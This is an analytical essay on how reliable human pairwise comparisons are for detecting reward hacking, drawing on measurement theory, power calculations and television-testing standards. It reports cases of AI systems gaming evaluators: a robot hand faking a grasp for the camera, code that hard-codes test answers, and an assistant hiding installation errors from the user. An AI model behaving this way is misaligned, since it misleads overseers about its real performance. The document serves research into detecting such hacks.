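# How Trustworthy Are Human Pairwise Judgments as Ground Truth for Detecting Reward Hacking?

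## What reward hacking is and what human comparisons are used to prove

An AI system hacks its reward when it scores highly on the reward used in training without doing what its developers wanted the reward to encourage. Developers who suspect this often show people two outputs, ask which is better, and treat the answers as ground truth, meaning the correct labels against which they test a model, a metric or a hack detector. But people can judge only what they can see, and an early case of reward hacking depended on this limit.

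OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) describes work with DeepMind's safety team to train simulated robots from human choices. A person watched two short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp and fooled the people judging the clips. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. They also conceded that the method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about correct behaviour.

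A rater is a person who judges outputs in this way, and a pairwise judgment is the rater's choice of the better of two outputs. Some studies also allow a tie or a "not sure". An absolute rating gives a single output its own score or category, such as "good" on a five-point scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Their raters could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them.

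Having people judge every output a system produces in training would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. They then train the system on those predictions. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the developers want.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how a stand-in can fail. Write J(π) for the total reward that a system can expect if it behaves according to some rule π. A proxy is hackable if there are two rules, π and π′, for which

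J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. But they prove that once the robot may also choose its actions at random, in any proportions, a proxy cannot be hacked only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all behaviour equally. A reward model fitted to a finite number of votes is very unlikely to meet that standard, so developers need some way to check what it has produced.

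### From votes to a reward model and back to votes

Researchers usually check for reward hacking by going back to human raters and having them judge the finished system's outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports the whole process, from training to this final check, for a language model that summarised Reddit posts.

1. Raters read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.
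2. The researchers fitted a reward model r to the votes. For each pair, training reduced the quantity −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. The result was a model that could score any summary, including summaries that no rater had seen.
3. They trained the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to write summaries that scored highly on r. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, partly because a reward model's scores mean less on text unlike the text it learned from.
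4. They asked raters to compare the optimised model's summaries with summaries that people had written, and looked at whether human approval had risen along with the score.

With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries better. With heavier optimisation, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores ran opposite to human preference. Those scores gave no sign of a problem, so only the new human votes could have exposed it.

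The cycle was much the same in 2026, at a larger scale. The company Arena runs public leaderboards on which users vote between the outputs of two unnamed models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Arena researchers Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to about 5 million of these votes and optimised an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, against it. When they used this reward alone, it kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. They added checklists of yes/no questions about each prompt and detectors for known hacks. In a blind vote on the leaderboard, the final model scored 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

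That vote establishes that Arena's users prefer the new model's images, but it is weaker evidence that the images are free of hacks. Ban and colleagues themselves found that pairwise votes carry little information about some properties, such as whether an image contains every object the prompt asked for. The votes in the final check also come from the same leaderboard as the votes that trained the reward model, so flaws that its users tend to overlook can be missed both in training and in the final check.

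### What developers want, what raters approve and what the reward model scores

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, make this problem easier to state. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for the cycle above.) They keep three quantities apart. R* is what the developers truly want, such as a correct program; establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. R^human is what raters approve in practice, often in a few minutes. R^train is what the reward model, or some other automatic stand-in for the raters, scores. If all three sit on one scale, the total error of the proxy splits in two:

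R* − R^train = (R* − R^human) + (R^human − R^train).

Some hacks exploit only the second gap, between raters and the reward model. Christiano and colleagues saw one in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to votes from the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. Anyone watching the game could have seen the problem, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that raters should keep voting throughout training.

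The robot hand exploited the difference between what the developers wanted and what the evaluators saw. Skalse and colleagues describe it as tricking the reward model, while OpenAI describes it as tricking the evaluators. Both descriptions fit because the reward model had learned from evaluators who mistook the pose for a grasp. More votes from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake.

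A fresh panel of raters measures only R^human. If the raters reject outputs that the reward model scores highly, the developers have good evidence of a hack. If the raters approve them, either the system has improved or it has become better at looking improved, and the developers cannot tell which from the votes.

### What a rater could notice

How useful the votes are therefore depends on the kind of fault. Some faults are obvious. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against several rewards and repeatedly got duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. They used human judgment to assemble 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with faults of this sort. HPS, a reward model built on human preferences, scored the sound image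 higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. A widely used aesthetic score did so in only 84. People can evidently see these faults when they look for them, so a human panel is a sensible check on the reward model. The result doesn't show why HPS missed them. The people whose votes trained it may not have minded such faults, or the model may have failed to learn that they did.

Other faults can be detected, but only with time, knowledge or a second source. *HARVE* (2026), a study of how to make reward models more robust, lists several from legal writing: citing invented cases or statutes, leaving out part of a legal test, and putting the burden of proof on the wrong party. A lawyer with an hour and a database would catch most of these, but a rater with three minutes might well favor the faulty answers because they sound authoritative.

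People can miss faults in generated images in the same way. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that training on preferences can push an image generator outside the range of pictures it originally learned to produce. If the reward checks only whether the lettering is correct, damage to the rest of the picture is easy to spot. If the reward is PickScore, a reward model that scores the picture as a whole, the images can still look good as the drift continues, so people hardly notice it.

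Other faults do not show in the output at all. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, includes a program that is supposed to sort documents into clusters. The tests use known documents, so the program just contains the expected answers and does no clustering, but it looks successful to anyone who sees only the test results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software for a user. The installation fails, the assistant redirects the error message to where the user will not see it, and a rater comparing two logs prefers the one that shows no error.

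Lang and colleagues also analyse training under these conditions. Let G be the true value of what happened, and let G_obs be the value a rater would expect after seeing only part of it. The rater overestimates by max(0, G_obs − G). Standard training on comparisons finds the behaviour with the highest G_obs, even with unlimited votes. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behaviour does not also have the highest true value, the system must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression, or both. Their proof assumes that raters choose sensibly given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

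Which class a fault falls into depends as much on what raters are shown as on the fault itself. The clustering program's trick is obvious to a rater who opens the code. The white lines in OpenAI's simulation let raters see a fault that the picture had hidden. It is also risky to apply results from one class to another, because a panel that spots every extra limb may still pass every program with hard-coded answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling the different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate.

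### Preferring an output and finding a fault

Asking people which of two outputs they prefer is a poor way to find out whether either is faulty, because one wins even when both are. A preference also combines many qualities into one choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that their model had learned to write longer summaries, and that its advantage over the human-written ones shrank by about 5 percentage points once they controlled for length.

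An overall win rate can hide faulty outputs even when raters catch them all. Suppose one in ten of a new model's outputs is faulty, and the model loses every comparison involving those outputs. If it wins 70% of the other comparisons, it still wins 63% overall. A developer who looks only at that figure will see an improvement and no sign of the faults.

Wen and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a single answer or program was correct and to give their confidence in steps from 0% to 100%. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count false approvals, where a rater judged an incorrect output to be correct. Preference votes alone can't provide that count, because a rater can prefer one output to another without judging it correct.

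Seeing two outputs side by side can still help a rater find a fault if the question names it. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of one of their models and found two recurring hacks: unrequested garbled text, and a drift towards photographic realism in images that should have looked like illustrations. Their automatic detector can find garbled text in a single image. Excessive realism is harder to judge from one image, so the detector compares the image with one that the original model made from the same prompt and checks for a shift towards realism. The original model's image serves only as a reference, and the verdict does not depend on which image is nicer.

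Whichever question raters answer, researchers usually defend the answers by reporting how often raters agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is whether judgments repeat and match one another. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether judgments measure what they are meant to measure. For example, ten people watching the robot hand through the same camera might all have voted the same way and been wrong.

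Stiennon and colleagues were aware of this problem from the start. In an earlier project on learning from human feedback, raters had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This was a good result for their purpose, because they had defined a good summary as one they judged to be good. Agreement with researchers would be weaker evidence that a program or a legal citation was correct, because the researchers could be wrong too.

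For programs, Wen and colleagues could measure both how well raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and how well they correlated with the truth (0.49). Random error alone does not easily explain the difference, because under the standard assumptions, raters who agree at 0.63 could correlate with the truth at up to about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. Shared habits probably account for some of the shortfall. The raters tended to test each program on a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average, so many of them could accept a program that handled the easy cases but failed on the hard ones.

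Some researchers already apply this caution to AI judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its results with a panel of three AI models from different developers and accepts only their unanimous verdicts, yet treats the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". It justifies the panel on the grounds that each model agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. This comparison uses human agreement as the standard and doesn't measure how often human graders make the same mistakes.

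## What measurement theory says raters can detect

Psychologists have modelled how people compare things for about a century. Their models predict how often raters will detect a fault of a given size, and help explain why raters' mistakes matter more once developers have trained a system to win raters' approval.

### Turning votes into distances

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the classic model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each time a rater looks at an output, the rater forms an impression of its quality. Impressions differ between raters and also from one look to the next, and the rater picks whichever output happens to make the better impression. Thurstone assumed that impressions of output i follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean q_i and standard deviation σ_i. If i wins a share p of its comparisons with j, the distance between them is

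q_i − q_j = z(p) × √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_iσ_j).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two impressions a rater forms in one comparison. The function z is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes zero.

Votes alone cannot pin down all these quantities, so researchers usually fit a simpler version, called Case V. It assumes that every output has the same spread σ and that the two impressions are uncorrelated. Then

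P(i beats j) = Φ((q_i − q_j) / (σ√2)).

The value of σ only sets the unit of measurement. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) chooses σ so that an output one unit better wins 75% of the time, midway between guessing and certainty. This unit is called the just noticeable difference (JND). For a difference of Δ JNDs, the formula becomes Φ(0.6745 × Δ). Some software instead sets the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions to 1. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2024) converts results on that scale to JNDs by dividing them by 0.6745.

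*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) offers an intuitive reading of the 75%, in which half the raters detect the difference and choose correctly, while the other half guess and are right half the time.

Most reward models use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

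Stiennon and colleagues minimized the negative logarithm of this probability in training. Under the model, the odds of winning depend only on the difference between two scores. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Case V gives 91%. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the choice between the models a matter of preference.

One JND corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a score difference of ln 3 (about 1.1), so a reward model that scores two outputs 1.1 points apart predicts a difference of 1 JND. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where 1 JND is about 191 points. The 69 points that Ban and colleagues' image generator gained are therefore a little over a third of a JND.

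### When the models mislead

Both models place all outputs on a single scale from worse to better. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a single score cannot represent that. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk explain that this usually happens when outputs differ in several qualities and a different quality decides each comparison.

Case V also assumes that people's impressions of all items are equally variable. Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) that without this, people do not notice equal differences equally often. If impressions of one pair have twice the usual standard deviation, a fault that would normally make an output lose 75% of its comparisons makes it lose only 63%. Faults in material that people find hard to judge, where impressions vary more, will therefore seem smaller than they are.

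Pooled votes also hide differences between raters. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone applied Case V to a whole group of people, and AI developers do much the same when they combine votes. If 57% of a group choose the sound output, every rater may do slightly better than chance, or 13% may always see the fault while the rest guess. A developer would want to know which, because in the second case the 13% could judge the outputs without the others.

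The term "just noticeable difference" can also mislead when raters judge quality, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk prefer "just-objectionable difference." They describe two damaged copies of a photograph, one blurred and one grainy. Anyone can tell the copies apart, yet raters may split evenly on which is better. An even split on preference is therefore not evidence that a fault is invisible.

At the other extreme, votes are a poor measure of the size of an obvious fault. In an example from the same guide, 23 votes out of 30 correspond to a distance of 1.08 units, but 30 out of 30 correspond to an infinite distance. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk avoid infinite distances by fitting all the scores together and assuming that very large distances are unlikely. Another remedy is to ask raters how much better one answer is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose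 between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and gave stronger preferences more weight in training. Their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

### Sensitivity and bias

A rater who rejects many faulty outputs may be perceptive or may simply reject a lot. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the early 1950s, separates the two. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that a rater rejects and F the share of sound outputs that the same rater rejects. Then

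d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a rater who cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, is negative for a rater who leans towards rejecting outputs and positive for one who leans towards approving them. The standard version assumes that the evidence for a fault is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound outputs.

Suppose one rater rejects 84% of faulty outputs and 50% of sound ones, while another rejects 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of 1, and both are right 67% of the time when half the outputs are faulty. But the first approves 16% of faulty outputs and the second approves 50%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a paper on people who make decisions with AI help, warns that the usual measures, such as accuracy, miss this kind of shift.

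The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how much each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard rule. A checker should reject an output when the evidence is more than β* times as likely from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)].

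V_CR and V_H are the values of approving a sound output and catching a faulty one. C_FA and C_M are the penalties for a false alarm and a false approval. If one output in twenty is faulty and the stakes are equal for sound and faulty outputs, β* is 19. A rater with a d′ of 1 who followed this rule would be right about 95% of the time but catch fewer than 1% of the faults. Developers who want raters to find rare hacks therefore need to make clear that missing a hack is much worse than raising a false alarm.

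Forced choice removes this problem if raters know that exactly one of two outputs is faulty, because a general readiness to reject then affects both equally and cancels out. Raters choose the output with the stronger signs of a fault and are right with probability Φ(d′/√2). *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) calculates that a d′ of 1 gives about 76% correct. One JND therefore corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

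A typical preference vote does not meet those conditions, since both outputs may be faulty or neither may be. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI judges in several languages, people still picked a winner in 53% of the pairs where human annotators had found invented content in both answers. A tie option also reintroduces a criterion, because raters must decide how large a difference justifies a choice.

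### Left and right

Forced choice can introduce its own bias. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, explain that people who judge one item at a time may favour one answer, while people who choose between two may favour one position. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1 picks the right-hand output in 60% of identical pairs. The rater will be correct 83% of the time when the sound output is on the right and 67% when it is on the left. A developer who always put the new model on the right would mistake this bias for an improvement. Showing each model equally often on each side largely solves the problem, because the average accuracy, 75%, is close to the unbiased figure.

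Such biases appear even when the options are identical. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, listeners who had to pick one of three identical sounds chose the first 38% of the time and the last 29%, and 15 of the 17 had a preferred position. Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, found that novices in forced-choice hearing tasks had no fixed preference but favoured whichever response had been correct on earlier trials. On one such task, at least 13% of their improvement with practice came from losing this habit rather than from better hearing.

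Careless raters may account for much of the bias in online studies. Testolina and colleagues included pairs of identical images in a study of image compression and found that raters clearly favored "Right". This preference disappeared after they dropped every batch of work that scored below 70% on very easy questions, which removed nearly half the batches.

The bias seems modest with text. *PARIKSHA* repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, so the second answer won 53% of the decided tasks. They suggest that the second answer may have made a fresher impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The lead is small, but it is about half as large as the effect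 of the small fault in the next example.

### A fault of a quarter of a JND

If a hack makes an output 0.25 JND worse in raters' eyes, raters who compare it with a sound version will choose the sound version in Φ(0.169), or about 57%, of comparisons. On Men and colleagues' reading of the JND, raters detect the fault in only about 13 comparisons out of 100, and most of their correct choices are lucky guesses.

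Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate formula for the number of votes needed to tell a win rate of ½ + δ from chance:

n ≈ (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² / (4δ²).

Here α is the probability of reporting a difference that does not exist, and 1 − β, the power, is the probability of detecting one that does. With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, the numerator is 7.85. Since δ is 0.067, the developer needs about 435 judgments. Halving δ roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed, as this table shows.

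| Size of fault | Sound version wins | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 JND | 57% | about 435 |
| 0.5 JND | 63% | about 110 |
| 1 JND | 75% | about 30 |
| 2 JND | 91% | about 10 |

Thirty judgments would be enough to detect a fault of 1 JND, but with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, they would detect the quarter-JND fault only about one time in ten. Otherwise, the developer would see no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the hack does no harm.

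Differences this small are common between whole models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, Lee found six with win rates within 10 points of an even split. The same was true of 14% of comparisons in a set of votes on generated images and 41% in a set on computer code. Lee leaves out ties, so these estimates of how many votes are needed are too low.

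Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before deciding whether a full study is feasible. If it isn't, Lee suggests using a fixed set of well-chosen prompts, arguing that preferences vary less from prompt to prompt. The evidence is mixed. Variation between prompts was about a third lower on MT-Bench, a curated test, than on Chatbot Arena, but the median margin between models was also smaller, at 28.5 points against 32.1.

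### A hack in one output out of twenty

A serious fault can be just as hard to find if it is rare. Take an optimised model that wins 60% of its comparisons when it does not hack. It hacks in 5% of its outputs, and raters reject 80% of those, so hacked outputs still win 20% of the time. The overall win rate is

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58%.

To detect the two-point drop, a developer would have to compare this model with an otherwise identical one that never hacks. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power, that takes about 9,500 votes for each model, or 19,000 in all. Developers seldom have such a hack-free model.

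Suppose the raters instead inspect outputs one at a time for hacks, and still catch 80%. They will flag a real hack in 4% of outputs on average, so inspecting 74 outputs gives them a 95% chance of flagging at least one. If they also reject 10% of sound outputs, only about three in ten of the flagged outputs will be real hacks, and an expert will have to sort them. This is far less work than collecting 19,000 votes, although 74 outputs would give only a rough estimate of how often the model hacks. Both calculations assume raters stay equally alert however rare hacks are.

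### Choosing the best-scored outputs also chooses errors

So far the errors have only blurred the picture. They do more harm when developers use scores to choose outputs, because the outputs with the highest scores tend to be those that raters overestimate. Write an output's score as its true quality V plus an error E. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the result for independent, normally distributed V and E. Measured from the average output,

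expected true gain = apparent gain × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

If quality and error vary equally, half the apparent gain from picking the highest-scored output is error, on average. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and a developer picks the highest-scored of 100 outputs. On average, its score will be about 3.5 points above the mean, with about 1.8 points from quality and 1.8 from error.

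Similarly, training a model on a reward makes high-scoring outputs more common. It also makes shared errors matter more than random ones, because a reward model learns from thousands of votes. One rater's random slip has little effect on the reward model, but a preference that most raters share, such as one for longer answers, does affect it, and training can then exploit that preference.

### Why a second panel may repeat the mistake

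A developer can expose the inflated half by showing the chosen outputs to new raters, if the new raters' errors are unrelated to those of the original raters. In the example above, the new raters would on average correctly put the chosen output 1.8 points above the mean.

Now suppose that half the error variance is random and half comes from a blind spot all raters share. The chosen output's 3.5 points then consist of about 1.8 points of quality, 0.9 of shared error and 0.9 of random error. A new panel of many raters will remove the random error but keep the shared error, so it will report a gain of about 2.7 points. The developer will correct the first scores slightly downward and still overestimate the improvement by half. If all the error is shared, the new panel will confirm the full 3.5 points.

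More votes do not help. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n raters has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of 0.5, ten raters reduce the variance by 45%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 50%, the same as two independent raters.

Even slight correlations between votes matter when the difference to be detected is small. Lee calculates that telling a 55% win rate from chance with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes. If all votes had a correlation of 0.001 with each other, no number of them would be enough. By the same formula, no number of votes could match the 435 independent votes needed for the quarter-JND fault once the correlation reached about 0.0023.

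Lee found almost no sign of correlation between votes on the same prompt in the Chatbot Arena data. This is weak evidence against shared blind spots, because few prompts came up more than once, and an error that all raters make in the same direction moves the average without making the votes look correlated. Suppose a hack reduces an answer's true quality but makes it look 0.25 JND better to everyone. The hacked answer will win 57% of its comparisons. After 10,000 votes, the margin of error will be one percentage point, and the developer will be almost certain that the hacked answer is better when it is actually worse.

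Experiments on people who check AI answers suggest that such common errors are a concern. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always correct, and tested simple procedures for helping them judge its answers. The procedures did not help overall, although in one study people judged the model's wrong answers more accurately after seeing arguments for both sides. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. A check is more independent if it draws on different information, such as the results of running a program or searching a legal database.

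### When the selection argument fails

The "half is error" result depends on its assumptions, and in some cases selection does no harm. If raters overestimate every output by the same amount, the ranking does not change. Selection also does not favour raters' errors if the developer chose the outputs for reasons unrelated to what raters approve of. For example, when a panel compares two models not trained on human votes, its errors are ordinary measurement errors.

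In other cases the harm is worse than the formula predicts, depending largely on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If very large errors are sufficiently rare and true quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the surviving outputs keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and quality is not, the surviving outputs eventually become no better than average, because huge errors put nearly all of them above the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and finds only a weak effect when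 errors are normally distributed.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-source reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, including those for 16,000 passages written by a chat model. This is some evidence against extreme errors in those reward models, but it doesn't test the errors of the people whose votes trained the models.

The argument also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, but Kwa and colleagues doubt this holds in practice. A system with limited effort or space may make its output look better by giving up some substance. Suppose the standard deviation of errors is twice that of quality, and the two have a correlation of −0.75. True quality then falls by a quarter of a point, on average, for each point of apparent gain.

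Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised text against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell. If the errors had been independent and normal, it should have kept rising, though more slowly than the smaller models' scores. They concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or some other process was involved. They also found that training the smaller models on more comparisons reduced the decline. But their setup had no human error, because the large model's scores were correct by definition. More comparisons helped the smaller models match the large model but could not have corrected errors in the large model itself.

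Where the simple model holds, a developer can correct for selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. If true quality and rater error have equal variances, the developer halves the apparent gain. The calculation requires the variance of the error, but repeated votes reveal only the part of the error that differs between raters. To estimate the part they share, the developer needs some outputs whose true quality is known from another source.

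## Vision-science standards and the practice reported in AI papers

Engineers who test television systems usually know the true quality of some of their pictures, because they start from a clean source and control what happens to it. Even so, they rely on people's judgments only when the raters, the room and the pictures meet certain conditions. The best-known list of these conditions is *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), usually called BT.500, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU first issued BT.500 in 1974, and the 2023 edition is the fifteenth revision.

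Many of the methods in BT.500 use absolute ratings, but its rules about raters and conditions make just as much sense for pairwise judgments. ITU explains only some of these rules, but the purpose of the others is usually easy to work out.

### Who may judge

The ITU asks for at least 15 raters, unless a particular method sets another number. Researchers may use fewer for exploratory work of limited scope, but should then call the study "informal". The ITU adds that the right number depends on how sensitive and reliable the test is and how large an effect the researcher expects.

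A larger panel is more likely to include someone who can see a subtle fault. Suppose that 13% of people can see it. A panel of three then has a 34% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 15 has an 88% chance. The researcher would still have to look at individual verdicts, because an average or a majority vote would hide the fact that one rater noticed the fault.

Raters may be experts in the kinds of fault the system produces or "naive", depending on what the study is for. But they should never have worked on the system closely enough to know it in detail. A developer knows where the system tends to fail, and so may catch faults that users would miss. They may also recognise the system's output and want it to win. These biases push in opposite directions, and readers of the results cannot tell which was stronger.

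Before a session, the researcher should test raters' eyesight with a letter or ring chart and their colour vision with colour plates. Otherwise, a rater who cannot tell red from green may honestly report that a discoloured picture looks fine. In a study of computer programs, the equivalent is checking that raters can read the programming language.

ITU also wants researchers to describe their panels in detail, including raters' age, gender and occupation. One study found systematic differences between different laboratories' results. ITU suggests that differences in raters' skill may explain them, but says this needs more research.

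### Preparing raters and running a session

Before the test, raters should learn how it works, what kinds of fault they are likely to see and what the grades mean. They should also see training examples that cover the range of faults. These examples must use different pictures from the test, but faults must be about as easy to see in them. If a training picture reappeared in the test, raters could repeat the verdict they had learned without looking properly.

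The first session should then begin with about five warm-up items, which ITU includes to "stabilize the observers' opinion". The researcher discards the scores from these items. Later sessions need only about three, and no session should last more than half an hour.

Items should appear in random order so that tiredness and adaptation do not always affect the same system's images. If raters always saw the new model's images last, for example, any loss of concentration would make them more likely to miss that model's faults than its rival's. Researchers can also repeat a few items in different sessions to see whether raters give the same answer.

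Judgments depend on what else raters see in a session, so the ITU recommends showing the full range of quality, or at least some examples from both ends. It also warns against reading most scores as absolute measures of quality. In a study of reward hacking, a mildly hacked image may look good beside severely hacked ones, and raters who see only the output of hacked models might come to accept the faults as normal. Including some images from the original model would give them a baseline.

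### Screens, lighting and distance

For laboratory tests, the ITU recommends a dim room, a neutral-coloured wall behind the screen, and a peak picture brightness between 70 and 250 candelas per square metre. Its second set of conditions imitates a home, with more light falling on the screen and a peak of up to 500, though these conditions are still slightly stricter than those in a typical living room. The same picture looks better or worse on different screens, so researchers should check the screens beforehand. They should also turn off automatic image processing on consumer screens, because it could hide faults or add new ones.

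Viewing distance determines how much detail raters can make out. The "design viewing distance" is the distance at which neighbouring pixels are one sixtieth of a degree apart to the viewer. It is 3.2 times the picture height for high-definition television and 1.6 times for 4K, or about 110 cm and 55 cm on a screen 34 cm tall. A rater who sits much further back misses fine detail and any faults that depend on it.

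Online studies of AI images seldom control any of this. When a 1,024-pixel image is shrunk to 256 pixels, a 12-pixel fault, such as two fused fingertips, becomes a smudge three pixels wide, and a rater may approve the image in good faith. Some newer tests of image compression instead magnify faults before raters see them.

### Choosing material that might fail

When results depend on the content of the picture, ITU asks for test material that is "critical but not unduly so", meaning that it is hard for the system but could still appear in a normal broadcast. There should be at least four items, half of them definitely critical and half moderately so. Hard material is more useful because researchers can allow for its difficulty when interpreting the results, but they can't infer from easy material how the system will handle hard cases. For finding weaknesses, ITU recommends items that stress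 one particular attribute.

Testing a system only on hard items would make it look worse than it usually is. The ITU therefore describes a way to estimate how often viewers will see each level of quality in practice. It has in mind systems that work well on most programmes but break down on a few.

1. Find a measure of how hard a picture sequence is for the system, and make sure that it ranks sequences as people would.
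2. Apply the measure to a large sample of ordinary programmes to see how common each level of difficulty is.
3. Have raters judge the system's output at each level.
4. Combine the results of the second and third steps.

The same method would suit a search for reward hacking. Suppose that a tenth of users' prompts ask for lettering in the image, and that a model hacks half of those and no others, or 5% of its images overall. A random sample of 20 prompts would contain no hacks about 36% of the time. With 20 lettering prompts, the chance of seeing none is about one in a million. The developer can then multiply the rate on lettering prompts by their share of all prompts to recover the overall rate of 5%. The difficulty is that a developer has to suspect that lettering is a problem before deciding to test it.

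### Erratic raters and margins of error

After the test, ITU allows researchers to remove raters whose scores are erratic. For each picture, they mark a score as an outlier if it is at least two standard deviations from the panel's average, or about 4.5 if the scores do not roughly follow a bell curve. Let P be the number of a rater's outliers above the average and Q the number below. The rater goes if outliers make up more than 5% of that person's scores and

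|P − Q| / (P + Q) < 0.3.

The second condition keeps raters who are merely strict or lenient from being removed. The researcher removes a rater whose 100 scores include four that are far too high and four that are far too low, but keeps one with eight that are far too low and none that are far too high. The ITU limits this procedure to small panels of non-experts, and researchers may apply it only once.

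This rule is sensible for hack detection too, since it keeps a rater who consistently marks down a fault that no one else sees. Another ITU rule is riskier because it removes raters whose scores correlate too weakly with the panel's average, and the only person to notice a hack might well be one of them.

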